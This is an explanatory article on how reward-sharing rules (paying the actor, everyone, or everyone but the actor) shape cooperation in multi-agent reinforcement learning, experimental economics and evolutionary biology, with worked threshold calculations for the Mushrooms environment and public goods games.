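# Reward-sharing rules in multi-agent games: paying the actor, everyone, or everyone but the actor

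## What are the rules for sharing a reward, and how do they differ?

In a multi-agent game, the reward each agent (a person, firm, animal or computer program) gets depends on what all the agents choose to do. Often one agent's act produces something of value, and a rule decides who receives it. The agent that acted may keep all of it, all the agents may split it equally, or everyone except the agent that acted may get a share. An act can also harm everyone. These rules matter because an agent concerned with its own reward will do whatever earns it the most, which may not be what helps the group most.

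Computer scientists study the rules with reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error. The program observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number, the reward, that indicates how good the outcome was. It then adjusts its policy, the mapping from what it observes to what it does, to collect more reward over time. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, an overview of reinforcement learning with many agents, point out that the aim becomes less clear once several programs learn in one environment. Each program's reward then depends on what all of them do, and the group may do badly if every program maximises its own reward.

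### Mixed motives, social dilemmas and free riding

At one extreme, all the agents in a game receive the same reward, so nobody can gain at another's expense. At the other, the rewards always add up to the same total, as in chess, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Games in between have mixed motives, meaning that the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classes the vast majority of real strategic interactions as mixed-motive. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a suite of more than 50 simulated worlds for testing groups of learning agents, and most of its test scenarios also have mixed motives.

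A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each agent gains by acting for itself, although all would be better off if all acted for the group. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of villagers with unrestricted access to a forest. Each villager profits from every extra tree they cut, but if they all log freely, the forest degrades and they all lose. The routine use of antibiotics on farm animals is similar, since the farmer benefits while drug resistance spreads through society.

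An agent that acts for the group is usually said to cooperate, and one that acts for itself to defect. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for a social dilemma: the group's total reward is higher when an agent cooperates than when it defects, each agent does better by defecting in at least some circumstances, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. The second condition is fairly weak compared with the many-person version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known social dilemma, in which each agent does better by defecting whatever the others do.

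Free riding means benefiting from others' contributions without contributing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains the reasoning: if the others produce the good, I will have it anyway, and if they don't, my contribution alone won't produce it, so I do better by not contributing in either case. If everyone reasons this way, the good is never produced, and strictly speaking nobody is free riding, because there is no good to benefit from. If only some people do, the group gets some of the good, but less than it could have.

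### Describing an act by two returns

An act's own return, a, is the reward it gives the agent that performs it. Its return to others, b, is the reward it gives each other agent. In a group of n, the act's total reward is therefore a + (n − 1)b. The forgone reward, c, is what the actor could have earned for itself by doing something else.

The first two, a and b, come from experimental economics, where they are called the internal and external return. In *Private costs and public benefits*, Goeree, Holt and Laury (2002) gave subjects tokens to keep or contribute to a common project. In one treatment, a token was worth 5 cents if kept. If contributed, it returned 4 cents to the contributor and 2 cents to each of the three other people in the group, so a = 4, b = 2 and c = 5. Contributing a token cost the contributor 1 cent but raised the group's total return from 5 cents to 10.

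Separating a and b lets an experimenter distinguish their effects. In the standard version of this experiment they are equal, so any increase in the return both reduces the contributor's net loss and increases everyone else's gain. If contributions rise, the experimenter cannot tell which of the two changes mattered. Most sharing rules present the same difficulty because they fix a and b together.

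Suppose an agent in a group of n takes an action that produces a value v. Under individual reward, the actor receives all of it. Under equal division, all n agents, including the actor, split it equally. Under exclusion of the actor, the other n − 1 agents split it. In the fourth case, shared harm, the action causes every agent, including the actor, to lose an amount h.

| Rule | Own return (a) | Return to each other agent (b) | Total for the group |
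|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reward | v | 0 | v |
| Equal division | v/n | v/n | v |
| Exclusion of the actor | 0 | v/(n − 1) | v |
| Shared harm | −h | −h | −nh |

For a given v, the first three rules distribute the same total value in different ways. A group that cares only about the total has no reason to prefer one of these rules to another, but an actor that cares only about itself does.

An agent may also care about other agents' rewards. The simplest way to model this is with a weight on others, w, which is how much an agent values one unit of another agent's reward relative to one unit of its own. An agent with weight w values an act at a + w(n − 1)b. At w = 0 it is selfish and counts only a. At w = 1 it values every agent's reward equally, so it values the act at the group total. Goeree and colleagues use a weight of this kind to model altruism in their subjects.

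### Five agents and four mushrooms

One simulated world contains all four rules. It was first released as Externality Mushrooms, part of the suite by Agapiou and colleagues. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt it as Mushrooms, in a collection of environments that run much faster. Five agents move around a map eating mushrooms, and the colour of a mushroom determines who gets the reward. A red one gives 1 to the eater. A green one gives 2, split equally among all five agents. A blue one gives 3, split among the four agents that did not eat it. An orange one takes 0.2 from every agent.

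| Mushroom | Rule | Own return (a) | Return to each other agent (b) | Total for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Individual reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Green | Equal division | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Blue | Exclusion of the actor | 0 | 0.75 | 3 |
| Orange | Shared harm | −0.2 | −0.2 | −1 |

A selfish agent that goes by the own return ranks the mushrooms red, green, blue, orange. The group, going by the total, ranks them blue, green, red, orange. Red and blue trade places between the two orders, while green stays second and orange last. (The orange mushroom in the original environment worked differently. It cost only the eater, 0.1, and destroyed red mushrooms nearby or far off with some probability, so it was a less pure case of shared harm.)

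The two lists are reversed at the top partly because the colours differ in how much reward they produce as well as in how they share it, and the designers attached the largest amount to the rule that gives the eater least. If red, green and blue all produced 2, the selfish order would not change, with own returns of 2, 0.4 and 0, but the group's total would be the same whichever colour a player ate. Rewarding only the actor is a problem for the group only when the actor passes up something worth more to everyone together.

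The actual payoffs create a dilemma even in a single round. In this example, each of the five agents eats one mushroom, red or green, and regrowth and digestion times, which change the totals over a whole episode, are left out. Each agent ends up with 1 if all five eat red, and with 2 if all five eat green, because each green mushroom gives every agent 0.4. But an agent that switches from green to red gains 0.6, whatever the others do, while each of the other four loses 0.4.

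A Schelling diagram shows this with two lines, one for what an agent earns by cooperating and one for what it earns by defecting, both plotted against the number of others who cooperate. Here, with m others eating green, a green eater earns 0.4(m + 1) and a red eater earns 1 + 0.4m, so the lines rise in parallel and the red line is always 0.6 higher. But each agent earns 2 when everyone eats green (the right end of the green line) and only 1 when nobody does (the left end of the red line).

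If all five agents eat blue, each receives 0.75 from each of the other four, for a total of 3. If one agent free rides by eating red instead, it still receives 3 from the others and adds 1 of its own, for a total of 4, while each blue eater drops to 2.25. A lone cooperator, eating blue among four red eaters, gets nothing.

### Splitting one payoff or pooling all of them

"Sharing the reward" can mean either of two arrangements, which are often confused. A rule may split the payoff of one act and keep every other payoff private, or it may pool all rewards, including whatever the agent would have earned by doing something else.

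The green mushroom is an example of a split payoff. The five agents divide its value equally, so each gets 0.4. The red mushroom gives its eater a reward of 1, which is not shared. An agent choosing between the two eats red because its own reward is larger.

Common reward pools all agents' rewards, including costs, and trains every agent on the same total or average. With the average, eating red now brings the eater 0.2, because the reward of 1 is divided among the five agents. Green brings 0.4, blue 0.6 and orange −0.2. An agent that maximizes only its own signal therefore ranks the mushrooms by their total reward to the group.

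Pooling reduces red's value to its eater by 0.8, while green brings its eater 0.4 under either arrangement. In general, when an act's reward v is divided equally among n agents, a selfish agent gains from the act only if v/n is greater than c, the reward it forgoes. Under common reward, the forgone reward is divided by n too, so the agent gains whenever v is greater than c, which is also the condition for the group to gain.

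The public goods game, the standard laboratory model of contributing to a common project, has the same structure as green and red. In the version that Willis and colleagues analyse, each player has a dollar and may put any part of it into a fund. The game multiplies the fund and divides it equally among all the players, who also keep whatever they held back. With five players and a multiplier of 2, a player gets back 40 cents from a dollar contributed and has a full dollar from a dollar kept, the same numbers as for the two mushrooms. Each player therefore earns more by keeping the dollar, even though the fund is shared equally.

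Costs work like forgone rewards. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) describes a member of a six-person team who is considering working five extra hours. She would bear all five hours herself but receive one sixth of the benefit. If the benefit is measured in hours, it would have to exceed 30 for the team before she gained from the effort, although the team as a whole would gain from anything above 5.

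*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) builds the problem into a game for language models. In one version with two agents, an agent can either answer its own question and keep 0.35, or give that up and pay a query cost to uncover a hidden danger in its partner's task, which earns the pair a team bonus of 1. If they split the bonus equally, the helper receives 0.5. At a query cost of 0.10, the helper gives up 0.45 in total, so helping is still worthwhile. At a query cost of 0.20, it gives up 0.55, so a selfish agent declines, even though the pair would have gained 0.45 overall. If the two pooled all their rewards and costs, each would bear half of the 0.55, or 0.275, and receive 0.5 from the bonus, so even a selfish agent would help.

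Splitting and pooling also belong to different levels of a simulation. How the agents divide a green mushroom is part of the game. The researcher decides whether the learning program then trains on its own payoff or on everyone's, and can change this without changing the game. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) explicitly separates the two levels. Each of its twenty environments has its own payoff structure, on top of which the user selects a private, integrated or cooperative reward for training.

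The term "individual reward" can mean two things. Guo and colleagues use it for the training setting without pooling, in which each agent learns from whatever reward it receives, including its 0.4 from a green mushroom that another agent ate. As a rule for a single act, the term is narrower and means that only the actor receives the reward the act produces, which is true only of the red mushroom.

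Common reward removes the conflict of interest, but some agents are trained in other ways because it makes credit assignment difficult. Credit assignment is the task of working out which action, by which agent, caused a reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) observes that a single shared reward doesn't show which agent was responsible, and that individual rewards are easier to learn from. Maisonhaute and colleagues give a small example with two agents gathering resources for a common reward. One agent sees a resource and walks away from it just as its partner picks one up elsewhere. Both receive +1, so the first agent may learn that walking away was a good idea.

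Pooling rewards can align an agent's incentives with the group's interests while making it harder for the agent to learn which of its actions earned the reward, so researchers have looked for rules between individual and fully pooled reward. Under one such rule, reward exchange, each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. When s = 1/n, where n is the number of agents, every agent receives the same amount, so the rule is equivalent to common reward.

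## When does each rule make it worthwhile to act for the group?

Reward exchange gives each agent a share of what the others earn. How large that share must be before an agent acts for the group depends on the sharing rule. The mushroom thresholds below are calculated from the published payoffs and are not themselves published results. Their formulas agree with those game theorists have derived for similar games.

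### The threshold weight

Suppose an agent can either act for the group, with returns a and b, or take an alternative that earns it c and gives the others nothing.

- A selfish agent acts for the group if a > c.
- The group gains from the act if a + (n − 1)b > c.
- An agent with weight w on each other agent's reward acts for the group if a + w(n − 1)b > c.

If the group gains from the act but a selfish agent loses, then at some weight between 0 and 1 the agent is indifferent. Solving for that weight gives the threshold:

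w* = (c − a) / ((n − 1)b)

The numerator of w* is the agent's net loss and the denominator is the others' total gain, so w* is how much the agent gives up for each unit the others receive. Similarly, in the altruism model of Goeree and colleagues, a person with a weight of 0.25 would give up at most 25 cents to raise others' earnings by a dollar. Because payoffs in that model are linear, it is best to contribute everything if the weight is above the threshold and nothing if it is below.

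In the treatment where contributing a token cost its owner 1 cent and gave three other people 2 cents each, the threshold is 1/6. In another treatment, the contributor got back 2 cents instead of 4, which raised the cost to 3 cents and the threshold to 1/2. Across all ten treatments, the thresholds range from 1/18 to 1/2.

For the five mushroom eaters, c is the reward of 1 that an agent could have had from a red mushroom. An agent that eats green instead gives up 0.6 and the others receive 1.6, so the threshold is 0.375. An agent that eats blue gives up 1 and the others receive 3, so the threshold is 1/3. An agent therefore needs slightly less concern for others to eat blue than to eat green, even though it gets nothing from blue.

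If all three colours are within reach, green is never the best choice at any weight. Red is worth 1 to the eater, green 0.4 + 1.6w and blue 3w. Blue overtakes green at a weight of about 0.29, when red is still better than both, and then overtakes red at 1/3. An agent switches straight from red to blue, and green matters only when there is no blue nearby. (Orange has no threshold of this kind, since any positive weight on the others makes a shared harm look worse.)

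### The same value under two rules

Blue has a lower threshold because it is worth more. To isolate the effect of the rule, suppose a mushroom is worth 3 under both equal division and exclusion of the actor. Under equal division, the eater gets 0.6 back, so it gives up 0.4 while the others receive 2.4, and the threshold is 1/6. Under exclusion, the eater gives up 1 while the others receive 3, so the threshold is 1/3, as before. Excluding the actor doubles the weight it must put on the others' rewards, because the amount it gives up rises by a factor of 2.5 while the amount they receive rises by a factor of only 1.25.

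For any value v, the thresholds are:

- Equal division: w* = (cn − v) / (v(n − 1))
- Exclusion of the actor: w* = c/v

The size of the group drops out under exclusion. However many others there are, the actor gives up c and they receive v between them. Under equal division group size matters a good deal, because it determines how much of the value comes back to the actor. With v = 3 and c = 1:

| Agents (n) | Actor's share under equal division | Threshold, equal division | Threshold, exclusion |
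|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | none needed | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When everyone is paid, even a selfish agent in a pair acts, because its half share is worth more than the reward it gives up. With three agents, it breaks even. In larger groups the threshold rises towards c/v, which is the threshold when the actor is excluded. The gap between the two thresholds is (1 − c/v)/(n − 1), so exclusion matters most in small groups, where the lost share is large enough to affect the decision. In a group of 100, the actor's share is only 0.03 and would rarely change whether an agent acts.

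### The linear public goods game

The public goods game, with its equally shared fund, follows the rule of equal division. Gunnthorsdottir and Thorsteinsson (2021), in *Reciprocity or community?*, give the payoff formula for the usual, linear version. In a group of n with a multiplier g, a player that has an endowment e and contributes x earns

(e − x) + (g/n) × (everyone's contributions added together).

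The ratio g/n is the marginal per capita return, the amount each group member gets when someone adds one more unit to the fund. In the notation used for the mushrooms, a and b both equal g/n, c is 1 and v is g. The game is a social dilemma when g is more than 1 but less than n. These experiments most often use groups of three to five, and in groups of that size, leaving the contributor out of the payout would make a large difference.

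Green and red mushrooms form a game of this type with a marginal per capita return of 0.4. Blue mushrooms have no single marginal per capita return, because the eater's return is 0 and everyone else's is 0.75.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, derived thresholds for both structures in a different form. They add a fraction α of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff and find the smallest α at which the best outcome for the group is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by changing only its own choice. For the public goods game, the smallest α is (1 − g/n)/(g − 1). Their n-player Prisoner's Dilemma excludes the actor from the reward, since a cooperator loses c, gives b to each of the others and gets nothing back from its own act. The smallest α for that game is c/(b(n − 1) − c).

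The group total includes the player's own payoff, so a player in the model counts its own payoff 1 + α times and everyone else's α times. Relative to its own payoff, it gives each other player's payoff a weight of α/(1 + α). With five players and a value of 3, α is 0.2 for the public goods game and 0.5 for the Prisoner's Dilemma. These give weights of 1/6 and 1/3, the same as above.

Apt and Schäfer also point out that adding players makes the dilemma harder in the public goods game and easier in their Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of this difference comes from what each game holds constant, rather than from whether the actor shares in the reward. In the public goods game a contribution has a fixed total value, so each share shrinks as the group grows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma each other player receives a fixed b, so every added player raises the total. Equal division can also make the dilemma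 easier as the group grows if each player's share is fixed. For example, if a green mushroom gave 0.4 to every agent whatever the group size, its threshold would fall from 0.375 with five agents to 0.17 with ten.

*Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014) similarly argues that, in experiments, a larger group might cooperate more only if its size raises the benefit of cooperating or lowers the cost. The claim that excluding the actor matters most in small groups applies when the total value is fixed, so that both rules divide the same amount.

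The two thresholds are closely related because both rules can be described as donation games, in which a cooperator gives up some reward to give its partner a larger one. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) notes that one linear public goods game among n players is equivalent to each player playing n − 1 separate donation games. Eating green instead of red amounts to giving up 0.15 in each of four such games to give each partner 0.4. Eating blue amounts to giving up 0.25 in each game to give each partner 0.75. The ratio of the amount given up to the partner's gain is 0.375 for green and 1/3 for blue, which is w* in each case. The same ratio appears in evolutionary theory, where the important quantity is how often cooperators meet each other. Equal division therefore has the same form as exclusion, except that the share returned to the actor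 reduces how much it gives up by helping.

Reward exchange can produce this weight even if agents have no concern for others. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and receives (1 − s)/(n − 1) of each other agent's, so its weight on each other agent's reward, relative to its own, is (1 − s)/((n − 1)s). Guo and colleagues use this ratio to set the amount of sharing in their training runs. A weight of 0.375 among five agents corresponds to s = 0.4, so each agent keeps 40% of its reward and passes 15% to each of the others. Willis and colleagues derive the same figure differently in their paper on Markov social dilemmas, by showing that full contribution to a public good requires s to be below the multiplier divided by n, which is 2/5 for a green mushroom.

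### Repeated play

A selfish agent may still cooperate if it expects to meet the same agents again. Suppose that the game has no known last round and that an agent values a reward in the next round at a fraction δ of the same reward now. This fraction, the discount factor, may reflect impatience or the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose also that all the agents follow grim trigger, a strategy in which each agent cooperates until somebody defects and then everyone defects forever.

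With green mushrooms, an agent that cooperates earns 2 in every round. If it deviates, it earns 2.6 once (1 from its own red mushroom and 1.6 from the others' green ones) and then 1 in every later round. So it gains 0.6 now and loses 1 in each later round. Discounted to the present, the later losses total δ/(1 − δ), which is at least 0.6 when δ is at least 0.375.

With blue mushrooms, a player earns 3 per round by cooperating, or 4 in the round when it deviates and 1 in each later round. Deviating therefore gains 1 now and loses 2 in each later round, so cooperation holds if the discount factor δ is at least 1/3.

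These are the same numbers as the threshold weights. In general a deviating agent gains c − a once and then loses a + (n − 1)b − c in each later round. Setting the gain equal to the discounted loss gives the lowest discount factor that sustains cooperation:

δ* = (c − a) / ((n − 1)b)

Under grim trigger, cooperating for one more round lowers a selfish agent's payoff by c − a, but the others then keep cooperating in the next round, which brings it (n − 1)b. Because everyone behaves alike, each agent receives as much from the others as it gives them. The two conditions therefore match: an altruist puts weight w on what the others receive now, and a selfish agent puts weight δ on the same amount, which it receives one round later.

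When everyone eats the same colour, each agent earns v, the full value of one mushroom, per round under every rule. Under equal division, an agent collects n shares of v/n, including one from its own act, while under exclusion it collects n − 1 shares of v/(n − 1), all from other agents. But with a value of 3, deviating for one round brings an extra 0.4 under equal division and an extra 1 under exclusion, so exclusion needs a discount factor of 1/3 and equal division only 1/6.

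The effect of group size carries over too. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, remark that the minimum discount factor for cooperation rises with group size in linear public goods games that adjust the marginal per capita return to the number of players. In the basic version of their own experiment, this threshold is 1/2 at every group size, because a cooperator gives up 4 points and the other members share 8, with none going to the cooperator. Participants played in groups of two, three, four, six or nine, in games of random length that averaged a minute, and could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. With time counted in tenths of a second, the discount factor was 0.998, far above the threshold.

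Average cooperation still fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. These averages include two other payoff tables, one with a stronger temptation to defect and one with a heavier loss for a lone cooperator. So meeting the condition is not enough to ensure cooperation. The experimenters attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do. Grim trigger is worthwhile in the long run only if every other player starts by cooperating. If four other players each do so independently with probability 1/2, all four will do so only one time in 16.

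Under these odds, their formula makes grim trigger the better choice above a discount factor of 0.91 for five agents eating green and 0.89 for five eating blue. The thresholds under the ordinary condition are 0.375 and 0.33. Even this stricter test predicts the direction of changes in cooperation better than the level. For groups of nine in the basic game, its threshold is 0.996. The experiment's discount factor was higher, at 0.998, but most players in those groups defected.

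*Intelligence promotes cooperation in long-term interaction* reports that in Sell and Wilson's (1999) experiment on repeated public goods games, a higher discount factor raised cooperation only when participants had to play grim trigger rather than choose their own strategies.

Willis and colleagues, in their paper on reward transfer, give further reasons not to rely on repetition. Repeating the game adds cooperative equilibria without removing the bad ones, so five agents that always eat red are still in equilibrium. If the agents know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Players may also have trouble detecting that somebody has stopped cooperating. A weight on others above w* avoids these problems in a linear game, because the agent prefers to cooperate whatever the others do.

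### Assumptions behind the formulas

The formulas assume linear payoffs, meaning each act adds the same amount regardless of how many others act. Hauert and McAvoy quote a review that found no linear public goods outside artificial experiments. In their model, the multiplier changes with the number of contributors. For example, with five players and a multiplier that rises evenly from 1 when one player contributes to 4 when all do, a player that contributes one unit gets back 0.2 if nobody else contributes, and 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 or 1.4 if one, two, three or four others do. A selfish player should therefore contribute only if at least three others do. There is no longer a single threshold weight, because what a player gets back depends on how many others contribute.

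One of Apt and Schäfer's examples is more extreme. Each player takes a fraction of a common resource, and the payoff per unit falls as the total taken rises. The group does best when the players take half of the resource in total. Near that point, taking slightly more hardly changes the group's total payoff but clearly benefits the taker, so an agent with any weight below 1 takes too much, though partial concern for others reduces the damage.

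The weight w may not be constant either. Goeree and colleagues suggest that a person willing to give up 10 cents so that somebody else gets a dollar might refuse to give up a hundred dollars so that a stranger gets a thousand. The price is 10 cents per dollar given in both cases, so a fixed w would predict the same choice.

The derivations also treat all agents as identical. This is harmless in a single round of a linear game, where each agent only has to compare its own weight with its own threshold. But it matters a lot under grim trigger, because one agent with a discount factor below the threshold will defect, and the others will then stop cooperating for good.

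Grim trigger also requires agents to notice a defection, which is a problem when effort is private, as it often is in teams. Players in Martínez-Martínez and Normann's experiment could see what proportion of the group was cooperating but not who had defected, which is enough for a strategy that punishes everyone. In Guo and colleagues' environment, an agent sees only an 11-by-11 patch of the map, so it would have to infer much of the others' behaviour from the rewards it receives.

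Finally, the thresholds assume that each act takes the same amount of time, which is not true in the mushroom game. In the version that Agapiou and colleagues describe, an agent digests a red mushroom instantly but is frozen for 5 steps after a green one and 10 after a blue one. If finding and eating a mushroom takes 10 steps, a green mushroom takes as long as 1.5 red ones, and a blue mushroom as long as 2. Setting c to 1.5 for green and 2 for blue raises the thresholds to 0.69 and 0.67, roughly double the earlier figures.

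*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) gives longer freezes for the same game: 10 steps for green and 15 for blue. On the same assumption about search time, blue's threshold would be 0.83 and green's exactly 1, so the group would gain nothing when an agent ate green instead of red. Willis and colleagues found in their study of Markov social dilemmas, however, that regrowth can make green worthwhile even for a selfish agent in the long run, because eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow and the other agents later eat those too.

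## What changes when the actor is left out of the shared reward?

Evolutionary biologists have compared equal division with exclusion of the actor under other names. In their models, the reward is fitness, an organism's expected number of offspring, and natural selection takes the place of choice, so a trait spreads if its carriers leave more offspring, on average, than organisms without it. *Relatedness in Trait Group Models of Social Evolution* (Pepper, 2000) distinguished whole-group traits, which benefit every member of a group including the actor, from other-only traits, which benefit every member except the actor. Both are common in nature and in theoretical models, but biologists had rarely separated them clearly.

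*When is bigger better?* (Powers and Lehmann, 2016), a review of how group size affects helping, gives examples that fit both cases, with the actor sharing in the benefit or left out of it. A meerkat on guard loses time for other activities, but it learns of an approaching predator along with the rest of the group. A honeybee that stings an intruder protects its colony but dies, so it doesn't benefit from the protection.

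### Weak and strong altruism

The biologist David Sloan Wilson had already drawn a different distinction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* explains. A strongly altruistic act reduces the actor's number of offspring, while a weakly altruistic act reduces it only relative to the recipients' number. For example, the actor in a weakly altruistic act might gain 10 offspring while each organism it interacts with gains 20.

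As Jones, Meynell and colleagues (2023) point out in *The role of the ecological scaffold in the origin and maintenance*, an other-only trait is always strongly altruistic, but a whole-group trait can be weakly or strongly altruistic, depending on whether the actor's share of the benefit covers its cost. Suppose an act costs 1 and a group of four splits the benefit equally. If the benefit is 6, the actor gets back 1.5 and the act is weakly altruistic. If the benefit is 3, the actor gets back 0.75 and the act is strongly altruistic, even though the actor has a full share. Eating a green mushroom is also strongly altruistic when a red one is within reach, since the eater gives up 1 and receives 0.4.

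Jones and colleagues simulated a whole-group trait of the strong kind. Their altruistic microbes took up nutrients 2% more slowly than the others but lowered the death rate of the whole population, themselves included. Sharing in this benefit was not enough for selection to favour the trait. When nutrients were plentiful, a single altruistic mutant took over the population in about 0.004% of runs, compared with about 0.6% without the slower uptake. When nutrients were scarce, the mutant took over in 4.4% of runs, because the populations were so small that chance mattered more than the difference in uptake.

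### Converting one rule into the other

*A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism* (Fletcher and Doebeli, 2009) divides each organism's payoff into the part due to its own behaviour and the part due to others' behaviour. If an act costs the actor c and produces a total benefit v, split equally among n group members, the actor gets v/n − c from its own behaviour and the other members get v(n − 1)/n between them.

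The same payoffs would result from an other-only act with a smaller cost. So a whole-group act with cost c and total benefit v is equivalent to an other-only act with

- cost c − v/n
- total benefit v(n − 1)/n.

For example, if an act costs the actor 1 and produces a benefit of 3 shared equally among a group of four, including the actor, the equivalent other-only act costs 0.25 and gives the others 2.25 in total. Selection acts on both in the same way. Including the actor among the recipients therefore matters only because it changes the actor's net cost and, for a fixed v, the amount left for everyone else.

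If a benefit of 6 is shared with everyone, the equivalent other-only act has a cost of −0.5, so the actor gains 0.5. If the same benefit goes only to the others, the actor loses 1 and their total rises from 4.5 to 6. The table gives everyone's net payoff for each possible number of carriers in the group.

| Carriers in the group of four | Carrier, equal division | Non-carrier, equal division | Carrier, exclusion | Non-carrier, exclusion |
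|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | – | 5 | – |

Carriers earn less than the non-carriers in their group under both rules, by 1 under equal division and by 3 under exclusion. Yet the trait can spread under equal division. If groups form at random, carriers and non-carriers have the same number of carrier groupmates on average, so the relevant comparison is between a carrier and a non-carrier with the same groupmates. With one carrier among the three groupmates, a carrier earns 2 under equal division and a non-carrier earns 1.5. Under exclusion, the carrier earns 1 and the non-carrier earns 2.

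In *Solving the prisoner's dilemma trap in Hamilton's model*, Fontanari and Santos (2024) compare the two rules in a model that the biologist William Hamilton proposed in the 1970s. Groups form at random, produce offspring in proportion to their members' total fitness, and dissolve, and the offspring mix before forming new groups. Under equal division, a rare trait spreads if the benefit is more than n times the cost, as it is here (6 > 4). Under exclusion, it dies out however large the benefit. If every organism starts with a fitness of 1 and the payoffs are a tenth of those in the table, rare carriers increase by 5% per generation under equal division and decrease by 10% under exclusion.

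### Assortment

An other-only trait can spread if its benefits go to other carriers often enough. Assortment, F, measures this as the proportion of carriers among a carrier's groupmates minus the proportion among a non-carrier's groupmates. It is 0 if groups form at random and 1 if carriers are grouped only with carriers.

Under exclusion, a carrier loses c but receives Fv more from its groupmates than a non-carrier does. The trait therefore spreads if F is greater than c/v, which is 1/6 in the example. If half the population carries the trait, F equals 1/6 when carriers make up about 58% of a carrier's groupmates and 42% of a non-carrier's. Both types then earn 2.5.

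The same reasoning for equal division gives (cn − v)/(v(n − 1)), or −1/9. These are the formulas for the threshold weight w*, with assortment in place of concern for others. The negative value means the trait can spread even if carriers meet each other slightly less often than chance predicts, though not if much less often. Fletcher and Doebeli take the extreme case of exactly one carrier in every group. Each carrier then earns 0.5 and everyone else earns 1.5 (first row of the table), so the trait declines even though its carriers gain from their own acts.

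Kinship is the most important source of assortment in nature, but there are others. *Two-level Fisher-Wright framework with selection and migration* (Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha, 2018) models a population in which offspring tend to stay in their parents' group. A strongly altruistic gene always disappears if everyone moves each generation, but it can spread if the migration rate is low enough. *The evolution of adhesiveness as a social adaptation* (Garcia, Doulcier and De Monte, 2015) models cells that can stick together. Being stickier directly reduces a cell's fitness, but stickier cells are less likely to be left outside a group, so they collect group benefits more often. This can make up for the loss even among unrelated cells. The benefit a cell gets back from its own stickiness becomes negligible in large groups.

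Biologists disagree about whether strong altruism can evolve without assortment. Fletcher and Zwick (2007), in *The Evolution of Altruism*, found that both weak and strong altruism can evolve in randomly formed groups that last for several generations. Santos and Szathmáry (2008), in *Genetic hitchhiking can promote the initial spread of strong altruism*, object that such models only postpone the assortment, because the founders meet at random but their descendants grow up among relatives.

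Fontanari and Santos found a better exception. In their version of Hamilton's model with sexual reproduction, every offspring needs two different parents from the same group. In a pair of one altruist and one non-altruist, both must be parents, so on average half their offspring inherit altruism, however unequal the parents' fitness. The altruist therefore has no disadvantage within the pair, and the pair still produces more offspring than two non-altruists would. In larger groups the effect is weaker, but altruism can still spread if it lowers the altruist's fitness only a little and raises the others' fitness a lot. The exception depends entirely on the mating rule, because the trait dies out as before if an organism can mate with itself.

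### Group size and negative relatedness

Biologists usually express such conditions with Hamilton's rule, under which a trait spreads if relatedness times benefit exceeds cost. Relatedness here means how much more likely than average the recipients are to carry the trait, whatever the reason. Pepper mainly argues that relatedness differs between the two kinds of trait, even within one population.

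The difference arises because the recipients of a whole-group trait include the actor, whose relatedness to itself is 1. In large populations, average relatedness is F for an other-only trait and 1/n + F(n − 1)/n for a whole-group trait. Pepper's findings follow from these two expressions:

- In groups that form at random, relatedness is 1/n for a whole-group trait and essentially 0 for an other-only trait, which therefore needs assortment.
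- Group size affects relatedness for a whole-group trait but not for an other-only trait.
- A given change in assortment has a larger effect on an other-only trait. In groups of four, raising F by 0.1 raises relatedness by 0.1 for an other-only trait and by 0.075 for a whole-group trait.
- Relatedness can be negative for an other-only trait but not for a whole-group trait. Even with one carrier per group, where F is at its lowest, the actor's relatedness to itself brings the whole-group average up to 0.

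For the group of four under equal division, the benefit term in Hamilton's rule is 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1. This 1.5 is the actor's own share. A biologist can count it as a benefit to a relative (the actor itself) or subtract it from the cost, and the prediction is the same.

When relatedness is negative, selection works against an other-only trait even if helping does not reduce the carrier's own fitness, because the help goes disproportionately to non-carriers. Random grouping in a finite population makes relatedness slightly negative, and Santos and Szathmáry give its value as −1/(N − 1) for a population of N. Suppose 12 organisms in their simulated population of 240 carry the trait. Each organism has 239 possible groupmates, including 11 carriers if it is a carrier itself and 12 if it is not. A carrier's groupmates are therefore about 0.4 percentage points less likely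 to be carriers, so carriers receive slightly less help on average than non-carriers.

### Whose payoff the actor's is compared with

Researchers disagree about whether weak altruism counts as altruism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, an organism can perform an act that gives itself 10 and its partner 20. Whatever the partner does, the act leaves the organism 10 better off, so many biologists regard it as individually advantageous. Wilson replies that in a mixed pair the altruist gets 10 and its partner 20, so selection within the pair favours the non-altruist. Powers and Watson, in *The Group Selection Debate and ALife*, take a similar view. They accept that counting individual benefits correctly predicts whether the trait will evolve, but argue that it hides the competition between groups that allows the trait to spread.

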